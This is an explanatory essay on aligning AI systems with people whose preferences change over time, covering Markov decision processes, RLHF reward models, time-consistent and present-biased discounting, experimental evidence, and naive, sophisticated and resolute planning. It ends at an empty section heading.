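# Aligning AI with human preferences that are not dynamically consistent

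## Decision processes, policies and why a fixed evaluator has an optimal stationary policy

Aligning an AI system with human preferences means building it to do what the people it serves would prefer. Engineers usually express those preferences as a number that is higher when things go better, and train the system to make that number large. This works well when preferences are stable, but often they aren't. Someone may plan on Monday to exercise on Tuesday, then on Tuesday prefer not to, despite having learned nothing unforeseen. Economists call this dynamic inconsistency: a person prefers a plan at one date but not at a later one, and no new information explains the change. People also revise the standards by which they judge their lives, and they judge an experience partly by the order of its parts.

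An assistant for such a person must decide which preference to serve, and it also faces a mathematical difficulty. In the standard theory of sequential decisions, one fixed rule, used every day, does as well as any plan, however elaborate. This result depends on assumptions about the evaluator, which are easiest to see in a case small enough to solve by hand.

### A small decision process

The theory's basic object is the Markov decision process, which dates from work on problems such as inventory management in the late 1940s and 1950s. It consists of a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probabilities that each action will lead from one state to another. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how that state was reached.

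Take an invented person who is either fit or unfit, and who each day either exercises or rests.

| State | Action | Reward that day | State the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfit | Rest | 0 | Unfit |
| Unfit | Exercise | −7 | Fit or unfit, with equal chances |
| Fit | Rest | 6 | Unfit |
| Fit | Exercise | 4 | Fit |

A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions. In one trajectory, the person starts unfit, exercises without success, exercises again, becomes fit and keeps exercising. The rewards are −7, −7, then 4 at every later step, forever. The return is the sum of the discounted rewards. Exponential discounting multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1, so each further day of delay reduces its value by the same proportion. With γ = 0.9, the return here is −7 − 6.3 + 3.24 + 2.916 + … = 19.1.

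*Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (Dewanto and Gallagher, 2021) mentions several interpretations of the factor γ: impatience, an interest rate of (1−γ)/γ (about 11 per cent per step when γ is 0.9), and a probability of 1−γ at each step that the process stops for reasons outside the agent's control. Under the last interpretation, the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted sum. Discounting also keeps an infinite sum finite, which is why the mathematician David Blackwell adopted it in 1962.

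### Kinds of policy

A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that turns the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, sorts policies by the information they use. A history-dependent policy may use everything that has happened so far ("exercise unless I exercised on both of the last two days"). A date-dependent policy, which the technical literature calls Markovian, may use only the current state and the date ("exercise when unfit, but only in January"). A stationary policy may use only the current state ("exercise when unfit"). Every stationary policy therefore also counts as date-dependent, and every date-dependent policy as history-dependent.

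A policy can also be deterministic, specifying one action for each situation, or randomised, specifying the probability of each action.

With two states and two actions, there are four deterministic stationary policies. If the rule can vary with the date over a thirty-day month, there are 4^30 deterministic policies, more than a billion billion. Simple policies are also more practical. As Grand-Clément points out, a history-dependent policy may require keeping a record of the whole past, and a doctor would have trouble explaining to a patient that a random number picked the treatment.

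### The theorem and why it holds

With finitely many states and actions, one reward function and exponential discounting, some deterministic stationary policy is optimal from every starting state. Grand-Clément calls this the "fundamental theorem of MDPs". *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same fact by saying that allowing policies to depend on the whole history brings no improvement.

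A policy can be optimal from one starting state and still prescribe a bad action in a state it never reaches from there. The theorem guarantees a policy that is optimal from every state at once, so it remains optimal even if the person ends up in a state the policy would never have led them to.

The proof first compares how the person weights future rewards on day 0 and on day n. On day 0, the rewards from day n onwards have the weights γ^n, γ^(n+1), γ^(n+2) and so on. Dividing these by γ^n leaves 1, γ, γ² and so on, which are the weights the person will use on day n. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) states that under exponential discounting, the value of a policy computed as though from a later date is proportional to its value computed from now, and that this does not hold under other kinds of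 discounting. Multiplying the value of every option by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. The person therefore faces the same problem whenever they reach a given state, and the day-0 self and the day-n self rank the ways of handling it identically.

It then makes sense to speak of *the* value of a state, V(s), meaning the best expected return obtainable from it on whatever day it comes up. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

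V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s,a) + γ · Σ P(s′ | s,a) · V(s′) ]

Here r(s,a) is the expected reward for taking action a in state s, P(s′ | s,a) is the probability of arriving in s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The value of a state is the best available combination of today's reward and the discounted value of wherever one lands. In the exercise example with γ = 0.9 the solution is V(fit) = 40 and V(unfit) = 20, which is quick to check:

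- For the fit person, exercise is worth 4 + 0.9 × 40 = 40, and rest 6 + 0.9 × 20 = 24.
- For the unfit person, exercise is worth −7 + 0.9 × (½ × 40 + ½ × 20) = 20, and rest 0 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.

Exercising in both states is therefore the best policy. Seen from ten days earlier, the unfit person's values of 20 and 18 shrink to about 7.0 and 6.3, so exercising is still better. The best policy does depend on how patient the person is. With γ = 0.5, a fit person should keep exercising, but an unfit one should stay on the sofa because the benefits come too late to outweigh the effort.

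The equation always has exactly one solution. Substituting any guess for V into the right-hand side gives a new guess, and two guesses that differ by at most d give new ones that differ by at most γd. Repeating the substitution therefore brings all guesses towards the same solution. In the example, fifty rounds starting from zero bring both values within about 0.2 of their true values.

No policy can beat these values, even if it depends on the history. Suppose someone follows a history-dependent policy for one day and then receives V of the state they reach. Whatever the history, the Bellman equation already takes the maximum over the actions available that day, so the total cannot exceed V of the current state. Repeating the argument gives the same bound for any number of days H. The leftover V term is weighted by γ^H, which goes to zero as H grows, so the bound also holds when the policy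 is followed forever. The stationary policy that takes a maximising action in every state reaches this bound. Other policies may tie with it, including randomised and history-dependent ones where two actions are equally good.

The proof assumes three things about the evaluator. First, it discounts at a constant rate. Under present bias (extra weight on whatever happens now), the rate is not constant and the common factor no longer cancels. Second, a single evaluator scores every date with the same reward function. A person whose standards change has a different r, and so a different equation, on different days. Third, each reward depends only on the current step, so whatever happened earlier adds the same amount to every option and does not affect the comparison. This assumption fails for someone who cares whether a holiday got better or worse as it went on.

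### What counts as the state

Whether a policy is stationary depends on what the state includes. Suppose the person in the example is moving abroad in a month and nothing after the move counts. On the last day, resting is best in either state, because there are no later days for exercise to improve. With two to five days left, a fit person should exercise and an unfit one should rest. With six or more days left, both should exercise. The best policy therefore depends on the date as well as on fitness, so it is not stationary if the state includes only fitness.

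If we replace the state "unfit" with "unfit, five days left", "unfit, six days left" and so on, the policy becomes a table from states to actions, so it counts as stationary. This is an example of state enlargement, which adds the clock, the history or the evaluator's condition to the state so that a rule depending on them counts as stationary. Grand-Clément notes that, in problems with a fixed end, giving each period its own copy of the states makes the stationary policies exactly those that would otherwise depend on the date.

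Systems that learn by trial and error can perform much worse when they cannot observe the time remaining. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a game of T steps. The player starts in state A and can stay there for no points or jump to state B for one point, but B is a trap in which the player loses a point on every later step. The best play is to wait T−1 steps and jump on the last one. An agent that can observe the remaining time can learn this. Pardo and colleagues write that an agent without that information can do no better than stay in A for ever. That is right for games of three or more steps, but in the two-step game jumping on a coin toss earns a quarter of a point on average. Randomising can therefore help when the state leaves something out, although it is never necessary when the state is complete. In one of their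 simulations, a hopping robot that received the remaining time as an input learned to throw itself forward as time ran out, which they call a "photo finish".

Memory can matter in the same way. In an example of Grand-Clément's, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. One always leads to a good state worth one point and the other to a bad state worth nothing, but the agent does not know which is which and must guard against the worse case. The best stationary policy tosses a coin every time, which guarantees a return of about 2.4 when γ is 0.9. A policy that tosses a coin only for the first choice, observes which state follows, and then always takes the action that leads to the good state guarantees about 4.3. This policy is also stationary if the state includes the result of the first choice.

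The state can therefore always be enlarged, but adding a clock multiplies the number of states by the number of dates, and adding a full history increases it much faster. Ten days into the exercise example, there are already more than 28,000 possible histories, counting both those that start fit and those that start unfit. If the state includes enough information, *every* policy is stationary, and the claim that a stationary policy is optimal then rules out nothing. The claim is informative only once the contents of the state are specified.

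### How human preferences become a reward

The exercise example came with its rewards filled in. For real people nobody has such a table, and engineers have to estimate one.

Engineers most commonly learn rewards from human comparisons. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student asking how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One reply drafts a polite apology, the other advises saying that you were busy and that professors have to deal with it, and a human labeller marks the first as better. Engineers use many such judgements to fit a reward model, a network that assigns each output a score r. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which people prefer output 1 to output 2 with probability 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of 2 for output 1 gives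 88 per cent. Engineers fit the reward model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. When people compare whole trajectories, such as two clips of a robot at work, the score of each is typically the sum of its step-by-step rewards. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the system's policy towards higher scores, usually with a penalty for moving far from the starting model. A shortcut called direct preference optimisation trains the policy on the comparisons without fitting a separate reward model.

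For chatbots, this set-up has usually been simpler than in the exercise example. As Lambert describes it, the system receives a prompt, produces a whole response and gets one score, with no next state and usually no discounting. Dates hardly matter until the system deals with the same person over many turns or days.

Fitting a single score also assumes that the judgements can be ordered on one scale, and they may not be. Zeng and colleagues describe three judges, each consistent, who rank three answers in different orders. Two thirds of their pooled votes favour the first answer over the second, two thirds favour the second over the third, and two thirds favour the third over the first. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The same cycle would arise if the three rankings came from one person on three different days.

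The other main source of evidence is behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers what an agent wants from what it does. This requires an assumption about how the agent's rewards lead to its actions, which Skalse and Abate call a behavioural model. A common one, Boltzmann rationality, makes each action's probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards, and β measures how reliably the agent picks the better option. With β = 1, the unfit person above, for whom exercise is worth 20 and rest 18, exercises on 88 per cent of unfit days. An observer who sees the 88 per cent can infer the gap of 2, but only by assuming a value for β and a way of discounting. Most work in the field assumes exponential discounting. If the person gives extra weight to today, an observer who assumes exponential discounting may attribute the skipped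 sessions to a dislike of exercise.

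## What dynamic inconsistency is, and the case of present bias

Call the person at one date, considered as a separate decision-maker, a self. The proof that some stationary policy is optimal relied on the day-0 self and the day-n self agreeing about how to handle day n. Preferences are dynamically inconsistent when these selves disagree even though nothing unforeseen has happened in between.

At each date, a person's current self has a best plan by the standards it holds then, and that plan gives an action for every situation that might arise. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, call a way of discounting time-consistent if, in every possible environment, the best plans of any two selves prescribe the same actions from the later self's date onwards, whatever has happened by then. Time consistency is another name for dynamic consistency. The plans must agree in every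 possible environment because a person can discount inconsistently for years without changing a plan, if they never face a choice that would reveal the inconsistency.

### Impatience, surprises, slips and cycles

A very impatient person can still be dynamically consistent. Someone who halves the value of a reward for each day of delay will take $100 today over $190 tomorrow, but they would also choose the $100 if asked about the same two payments a month ahead. Cheung (2024) draws the contrast with two exponential discounters who never change their minds, one who always takes the smaller, sooner reward and one who always waits for the larger.

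Dropping a plan because of news isn't dynamic inconsistency either. Suppose someone plans on Monday to run on Tuesday, then wakes up on Tuesday with a sprained ankle. Their full plan was to run unless injured, so resting follows it. *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2019) makes the same point about an unexpected medical bill that pushes someone over budget. The test is whether the runner would have agreed on Monday to rest on Tuesday if they had a sprained ankle.

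Random error is harder to rule out from a single case. A person might always prefer fruit to chocolate but press the wrong button one time in ten, both when ordering a snack in advance and when confirming the order. They will order fruit and then switch to chocolate 9 per cent of the time, and do the opposite 9 per cent of the time. These reversals cancel out, so the overall share choosing chocolate stays the same, and a shift in that share needs another explanation.

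Intransitive preferences are inconsistent within a single date. A person might prefer running to swimming, swimming to cycling and cycling to running, which leaves no best option. They could hold these same preferences on both Monday and Tuesday. A dynamically inconsistent person can have a transitive ranking every day, but Tuesday's ranking differs from Monday's.

### Why exponential discounting is special

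In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz showed that if the weight on a reward depends only on how far away it is, exponential discounting is the only dynamically consistent form of discounting. The result assumes that the person values each day's events by the same measure at every date and adds up the weighted values.

To prove this, let D(t) be the weight on a reward t days away, with D(0) = 1 and D(1) = γ. Suppose one reward is due on day 1 and another on day 2. On day 0, a unit of the later reward is worth D(2)/D(1) units of the earlier one. On day 1, the earlier reward has arrived and the later one is a day away, so the ratio is D(1)/D(0) = γ.

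If the two ratios differ, some pair of rewards will produce a reversal. Suppose the ratio is 0.9 on day 0 and 0.6 on day 1, and a person can choose between 100 on day 1 and 130 on day 2. On day 0, the later reward is worth as much to them as 117 on day 1, so they plan to wait. On day 1 it is worth only 78, so they take the 100 instead. Consistency therefore requires D(2)/D(1) = γ, so D(2) = γ². The same argument for rewards on days 2 and 3 gives D(3) = γ³, and so on for every delay.

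Lattimore and Hutter drop the assumption that only delay matters and let the agent have a different list of weights at each age. They write d(k,t) for the weight that the agent at age k puts on a reward at date t. They prove that the agent is consistent exactly when each later list is the first list multiplied by a constant, meaning that for every k there is a constant α such that d(k,t) = α · d(1,t) for all dates t from k onwards. As in the exponential case, this rescaling doesn't change how the agent ranks plans, so the agent never disagrees with its earlier selves. If the lists at two ages are not proportional, there is a pair of dated rewards, like the one above, from which the agent will choose differently at those ages.

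So an evaluator is consistent exactly when it sets a weight for each calendar date at the outset, in any pattern, and never changes the weights except by rescaling them all by the same factor. The person in the earlier example who was moving abroad, and for whom nothing after the move counted, meets this condition even though their weights drop to zero on a fixed date instead of declining exponentially. Their best action changes from exercise to rest as the move approaches, but on the first day they already planned to rest on the last, so they never abandon a plan.

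Another agent, by contrast, always cares equally about the current step and the next one, and about nothing beyond, so its cut-off moves forward with each step. Lattimore and Hutter put this agent in an environment where it can collect only one reward, worth 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second, 3/4 at the third and so on. At the first step, the agent prefers to wait and collect 2/3. At the second, it prefers to wait for 3/4. It keeps waiting forever and collects nothing. An exponential discounter with γ = 0.9 waits two steps and takes the 3/4, because the next reward of 4/5 would be worth only 0.72 after a step's delay.

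Programs that play games by searching a fixed number of moves ahead have this kind of moving cut-off. Lattimore and Hutter write that this seems to cause serious trouble only rarely in practice, presumably because most games don't have rewards arranged like this. They also prove that small inconsistencies do limited damage. An agent's loss, judged by its first self's weights, is bounded by the sum of the step-to-step shifts in the weights, taken until the remaining rewards are negligible. Rounding errors in γ, for example, cannot cause large losses for an otherwise exponential agent.

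Discounting exponentially at every age doesn't guarantee dynamic consistency, however, because the discount factor can change. Suppose someone discounts each year by a factor of 0.9 at age 20 and 0.95 at age 40. At 20, they prefer $100 at age 40 to $108 at age 41, because they value the $108 the same as about $97 at age 40. At 40, they value it at about $103 and choose to wait. They have become more patient than they planned to be, which is still dynamic inconsistency.

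### Halevy's three properties

Many experiments ask people on one day about rewards now and rewards later, and infer from the answers that they will change their minds. That inference needs an extra assumption, which the economist Yoram Halevy isolated. Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separates three properties, which are easiest to see as three questions to the same person:

- Today, how much would you need next week to give up $100 now?
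- Today, how much would you need in five weeks to give up $100 in four weeks?
- Four weeks from now, how much would you need a week later to give up $100 on the spot?

Preferences are stationary if the first two answers match, meaning that on any given day only the amounts and the gap between the dates matter. They are time-invariant if the first and third match, so that the person treats "now against next week" the same way whatever today's date is. They are time-consistent if the second and third match, since those two concern the same payments on the same dates. The full definitions require this for all amounts and delays. Any two of the properties imply the third, because if two pairs of answers match, so does the remaining pair.

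| Evaluator | Stationary preferences | Time-invariant | Time-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, same γ for life | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Extra weight on the present, equally at every age | No | Yes | No |
| Equal weight on every day up to a fixed date, none after | No | No | Yes |
| Exponential, with γ rising with age | Yes | No | No |

Strotz's theorem applies to the time-invariant rows. If weights depend only on delay, preferences are time-invariant, so they are consistent exactly when they are stationary. This may be why people so often confuse consistency with stationarity. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity. In Schwarz's example, someone who cares about having wine on day 10 in particular violates stationarity but never disagrees with a later self about whether to have it.

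Stationarity in Halevy's sense describes how someone ranks dated rewards, while a stationary policy is a rule for choosing actions that depends only on the current state. Neither implies the other. A present-biased person who never exercises follows a stationary policy, though their preferences are not stationary. An exponential discounter facing a deadline may have stationary preferences over payments and still need a rule that changes with the date.

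### Two formulas for present bias

Hyperbolic discounting gives a reward t steps away the weight 1/(1+kt), where a larger k means steeper discounting. Suppose k = 0.25 per day and a person can choose between $100 on one day and $110 the day after. Thirty days before the first payment, the $100 is worth 100/8.5 = 11.8 and the $110 is worth 110/8.75 = 12.6, so the person intends to wait. On the day of the first payment, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 is worth only 110/1.25 = 88, so they take the $100. The preference changes six days before the first payment, when both options are worth exactly 40. After that, the person prefers the $100.

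Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, the present has weight 1 and a step t periods later has weight βδ^t, where δ is an ordinary exponential discount factor and β, which is below 1, measures present bias. With β = 0.75 and δ = 0.99, the $110 is worth about $82 on the day the $100 is available, so the person again takes the smaller sum. One day earlier, they still plan to wait, because β multiplies both options and cancels. Their preference changes only when the $100 becomes immediate. Economists like the formula partly because discounting between future dates remains exponential.

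Hyperbolic weights are also hard to use in problems without an end, because they shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite. A steady reward of 1 per day would have infinite value, so theorists have to restrict the environment or change the formula before they can compare policies.

Both formulas can produce reversals when the outcomes are not money. Skalse and Abate describe an agent with hyperbolic discounting and k = 1 that can buy a gym membership (utility −1), then exercise (−16), then enjoy the benefits (30). At the start, the whole sequence is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home for 0. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, while going home is still worth 0. An agent that buys the membership and then follows its new preference ends up with −1, which is worse than never buying it.

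The same thing can happen to the unfit person from the exercise example, for whom exercise was worth 20 and rest 18 when γ was 0.9. Suppose we keep δ = 0.9, multiply the value of everything after today by β, and assume that from tomorrow on the person acts optimally under exponential discounting. Exercise today is then worth −7 + 27β and rest is worth 18β, which makes rest the better choice whenever β is below 7/9, or about 0.78. With β = 0.75, exercise is worth 13.25 and rest 13.5. From today's perspective, the best plan is to rest now and start tomorrow. But the values will be the same tomorrow, and a person who believes the plan each time never starts. If they were already fit, they would keep exercising, because exercise would be worth 31 and rest 19.5.

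### The evidence from food and work

Whether real people have a β of 0.75, 0.95, or no stable β is an empirical question, and the answer depends heavily on what they are choosing.

Some of the clearest reversals involve food. In a 1998 experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen, which Cohen and colleagues review, people chose a snack to eat a week later. When the time came, the experimenters unexpectedly let them choose again. Across conditions, people chose unhealthy snacks 51 per cent of the time in advance and 83 per cent of the time when they were about to eat. Random mistakes, made independently and at the same rate each time, would not have changed that share.

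Cohen and colleagues also describe a 2007 study in which thirsty people chose between a squirt of juice and an alternative that always came five minutes later. Roughly 40 per cent chose the earlier squirt when it was available immediately, 30 per cent when it was ten minutes away and 20 per cent when it was twenty minutes away. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting with a very short "present" explains the first drop but not the second, which looks more like hyperbolic discounting.

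Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger (2013), in *Working Over Time*, compared choices about work and money in the same people. They recruited 102 participants at Berkeley for seven weeks, with a $100 bonus at the end for those who completed everything. The work consisted of transcribing blurry Greek letters and clearing rows in Tetris, tedious tasks that each took somewhat under a minute. In week 1, participants divided tasks between weeks 2 and 3 at various exchange rates. In week 2, they divided them again without seeing their earlier answers. One of these decisions, drawn at random, determined which tasks they had to do. Everyone did some compulsory tasks before each decision, so they knew how tedious the tasks were.

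The 80 participants in the main analysis planned an average of 26.59 tasks for week 2. When week 2 arrived, they chose an average of 24.12, about 9 per cent fewer. The estimate of β for tasks was 0.888. For money, which the researchers paid in cash on the spot when it was due "now", the estimate was 0.974 using all the delays and 0.988 using only three-week delays. The second estimate was not statistically distinguishable from 1.

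Participants differed considerably from the average. The researchers classified 56 per cent as present-biased about work and 29 per cent as biased in the opposite direction, meaning they took on more work when the day came than they had planned. A person's present bias about work also had almost no correlation with their present bias about money (−0.05), so their β for money would have been almost useless for predicting when they would put off a chore. The work measure had some predictive value, since participants who made more present-biased choices about work were more likely to accept a later offer to bind themselves to their plans.

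Halevy objects that people made the first decision about work in a laboratory and the second online. The lottery that picked which decision would count also gave first-week choices a 10 per cent chance and second-week choices a 90 per cent chance, so people's attitudes to risk could have distorted their answers. These objections are fair, but a later experiment suggests that uncertainty may hide present bias. Reddinger (2025) had workers allocate thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, choosing either two days ahead or when the work was imminent, and found far greater present bias when the consequence of a choice was certain. If that holds generally, experiments that pick one decision at random will tend to underestimate present bias.

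### Is it taste, or access to cash?

Money is an odd way to measure impatience, because people needn't spend it when they get it. Someone who can borrow at ordinary rates should take $110 tomorrow over $100 today however badly they want to spend, since they can borrow $100 now and repay it with money left over, so their choice reflects the interest rate rather than their impatience. Someone with rent due tonight and no credit can make the same choices as someone with present bias. They might sensibly take the $100 today, yet prefer to wait for the $110 when both payments are a month off and they expect to have cash.

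Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016), in *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, tested the idea by randomly assigning low-income American households to take a survey before or after payday. Those surveyed before payday looked more present-biased in choices about money, but not in choices about real work. If they simply had a stronger taste for the present before payday, it's hard to see why it would affect only their choices about money. Dean and Sautmann (2020), in *Credit Constraints and the Measurement of Time Preferences*, found in Mali that people's answers changed with their savings and with financial shocks, and concluded that such experiments provide information about credit constraints.

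Balakrishnan et al., in *How soon is now?*, describe a lively debate about this, in which other researchers see little evidence that people connect moderate experimental payments with their wider finances. If people think about a $20 prize in isolation, the argument about borrowing is much weaker. But the payday result still needs an explanation.

In his own experiment, Halevy put his three questions to first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. The students chose between $100 and various amounts a week later. They first made this choice for payments starting that day and for payments starting in four weeks, then chose again when the four weeks had passed. Of 117 students, 48 per cent gave exactly the same answer both times about the same pair of dates, and 60 per cent gave answers that matched to within one dollar. In a second version, with 59 students who did not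 know in advance that they would choose again, the figures were 42 and 56 per cent.

Most of the other students were not present-biased in the textbook way. Of the 61 in the main experiment whose answers changed, 37 shifted towards the present, a share not significantly different from half. Only 3 of the 117 showed the pattern that the standard formulas predict, with the same extra pull towards immediate money at both sessions and less of it for money a month away. A one-day experiment would also have misclassified many students, because 25 looked stationary in the first session but later changed their minds, and 15 looked non-stationary but stuck to their plans.

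A shortage of cash seems to explain some of the changes here too. Twenty-five students took every immediate payment in at least one session's $100 list, as one would expect of somebody short of money. They account for 18 of the 37 shifts towards the present. When Halevy leaves them out, the share with exactly matching answers rises to 55 per cent. Even so, a sizeable group who showed no sign of needing cash still changed their minds.

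The pooled estimates fit this pattern of a small effect for money and a larger one elsewhere. *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (2021) covered experiments that, like the Berkeley one, let people divide a budget between dates. It found present bias on average, but the estimates varied widely and researchers had a modest tendency to over-report the bias. In the money studies, the estimates also depended on how long participants had to wait for the supposedly immediate payment.

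Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2025), in *A meta-analysis of quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, combined 86 studies. After correcting for selective reporting, they estimated β at 0.938 for money, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.905 to 0.972. For other rewards they estimated it at 0.750, with an interval from 0.643 to 0.857 and no sign of selective reporting. People showed more present bias for work than for money, but less than for rewards such as food. In the exercise example, the unfit person would go to the gym with a β of 0.938 but not with a β of 0.750, though the tipping point of 0.78 lies well inside the interval for other rewards.

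## Three ways to plan when preferences will change

An exponential discounter can work out the best plan once and then follow it. A present-biased person can't, because the plan that looks best today may not look best tomorrow. They could hold themselves to the original plan, or replan every day and assume that they will follow through, or plan around what they expect their later selves to do. Skalse and Abate define these approaches as policies:

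- A resolute policy is best by the standards held at the start, and the agent keeps to it afterwards. Economists call it the precommitment plan.
- A naive policy takes, at each date, the first step of the plan that looks best at that date. The agent falsely believes that it will carry out the rest.
- A sophisticated policy has each self do what is best for it given what later selves will in fact do. Economists also call this an equilibrium, because the selves resemble players in a game, none of whom gains by changing only their own move.

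Let d(t) be the weight on a reward t steps away. After n steps, a resolute agent still gives a reward t steps ahead its original weight, d(n+t). Naive and sophisticated agents both give it the weight d(t), as if the process had just begun. The naive agent chooses as though it controlled all its later actions, while the sophisticated agent takes its later actions as given and chooses only the current one.

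### Three agents at the gym

The three policies lead to different choices in Skalse and Abate's gym example, where buying a membership gives a reward of −1 on day 0, exercising gives −16 on day 1, and the benefit on day 2 is 30. If a reward t days away is weighted by 1/(1+t), the whole plan is worth 1 on day 0, but on day 1 exercising is worth −1 and going home is worth 0.

The resolute agent buys the membership. On day 1 it still uses the day-0 weights, which make exercising worth −8 + 10 = 2, so it exercises. The naive agent also buys, expecting to exercise, but on day 1 it values exercising at −1 and going home at 0, so it goes home. The sophisticated agent first works out what it would do on day 1. It predicts that it would go home, so a membership would cost 1 and bring nothing, and it doesn't buy one.

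| Policy | Day 0 | Day 1 | Value by day-0 standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolute | Buy | Exercise | 1 |
| Naive | Buy | Go home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Go home | – | 0 |

The sophisticated agent would benefit from a contract that charged it 2 for skipping the session. On day 1, exercising would then be worth −1 to it and going home −2, so it would exercise and never pay the penalty. On day 0, it would pay up to 1 for the contract. The naive agent would see no reason to sign, because it already expects to exercise.

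Skalse and Abate prove that under exponential discounting, the optimal, resolute, naive and sophisticated policies are the same. Resolute and naive agents agree because moving the starting date multiplies every value by the same number. A policy is sophisticated if no self can improve it by changing only its current action. Under exponential discounting, its values therefore satisfy the Bellman equation, which has only one solution. In the gym example with γ = 0.9, buying and exercising is worth 8.9 from day 0, and exercising is worth 11 on day 1, so all three agents exercise. With γ = 0.5, the values are −1.5 and −1, so all three stay at home.

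### Is a naive planner exploitable?

In naive planning, the agent makes a plan based on its current preferences, takes the first step, and then plans again. This is simple because the agent doesn't have to predict its own later behaviour, but it mistakenly assumes that it will take the next step of its current plan.

This mistake matters most when the hard part of a project comes late. *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2002) shows that naive people may put money or effort into starting a project and never finish it when the later stages are more burdensome than the earlier ones. The gym example has this structure, with a fee of 1 followed by an effort of 16.

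A trader can also profit from the mistake. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) describes an agent with the gym's weights that can have 16 on Tuesday or 30 on Wednesday. The agent values these at 8 and 10 on Monday, but at 16 and 15 on Tuesday. If a naive agent owns the 16, it will pay a trader 1 on Monday to swap it for the 30, then another 0.5 on Tuesday to swap back. It ends up with the same 16 and has lost 1.5 in fees.

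Economists and philosophers call such a series of trades a money pump or a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) notes that some versions work even on people who foresee every offer, if their preferences are intransitive. In the Tuesday example, however, a sophisticated agent avoids the pump by refusing Monday's trade, because it foresees that it would reverse the trade.

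Sophisticated agents can be exploited in a different way. Suppose one owns the 30 and hears on Monday that a trader will offer 16 for it on Tuesday. It knows that it will accept, which cuts the value of its claim from 10 to 8, so on Monday it would pay the trader up to 2 to withdraw the offer. Neither a naive nor a resolute agent would pay, because both expect to refuse the offer, though only the resolute agent would actually refuse.

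### Foresight with costs and with rewards

Whether foresight helps depends on whether the costs or the rewards are immediate. *Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) compares two problems about a cinema that shows a better film each Saturday for four weeks, starting this week. The films are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to a person who halves the value of everything in the future (β = ½) and otherwise doesn't discount.

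In one problem, the person must write a report on one of these Saturdays and miss that day's film. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever they write it. Someone without present bias writes it in week 1 and misses the film worth 3. A naive person compares losing 3 now with losing 5 next week, which feels like 2.5, and waits. They wait again in week 2 (5 against 4) and week 3 (8 against 6.5), so they write it in week 4 and miss the best film, worth 13. A sophisticated person knows that they would put the report off in week 3. In week 2 they therefore compare losing 5 now with losing 13 in week 4, which feels like 6.5, and write the report. In week 1 they know they will write it in week 2, so they wait one week.

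In the other problem, the person has a coupon for one film. Someone without present bias saves it for week 4. A naive person plans to do the same but gives in to the great film in week 3, because 8 now beats half of 13. A sophisticated person foresees giving in. In week 2 they would take the 5, because waiting would bring only the 8, which feels like 4. In week 1, waiting would therefore bring only the 5, which feels like 2.5, so they use the coupon on the mediocre film.

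| | No present bias | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report: value of the film missed | 3 | 13 | 5 |
| Coupon: value of the film seen | 13 | 8 | 3 |

With the coupon, every self is worse off under foresight than under the resolute plan of waiting for the best film. The week-1 self values that film at 6.5 but settles for 3. The selves of weeks 2, 3 and 4 get nothing, though they would have valued the best film at 6.5, 6.5 and 13. The naive outcome is also better than the foresighted one for the first three selves, and no different for the last. For activities that a person must do exactly once, O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when the costs are immediate, sophisticated people never end up with an outcome that some alternative would improve for one self without harming another, but naive people may. When the rewards are immediate, the reverse is true.

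Foresight can also make people overdo self-control. In another of their examples, someone must write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The paper is worth 12 if written on Friday and 18 on either other day, and the sport they miss is worth 3, 8 and 13 on the three days respectively. Saturday is best overall, and someone with no present bias would write the paper then. But a sophisticated person with β = ½ knows that on Saturday they would postpone until Sunday, so they write a worse paper on Friday.

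A stranger case involves three dates. On the first, the activity costs 1 and brings no reward. On the second, it brings an immediate reward of 5 and a later cost of 8. On the third, it brings a reward of 1 at no cost. A sophisticated person with β = ½ foresees giving in to the immediate reward on the second date, so they do the activity on the first. Someone watching them would find it hard to guess that they wanted to do it on the third.

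Real people show signs of both kinds of planning. O'Donoghue and Rabin mention alcohol clinics and Christmas savings clubs as evidence of sophistication, since a naive person wouldn't pay to limit their own choices. But people also repeatedly fail to quit smoking while predicting that they will have the willpower tomorrow. A partially naive person knows they will be present-biased later but misjudges how strongly.

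### How bad the losses can get

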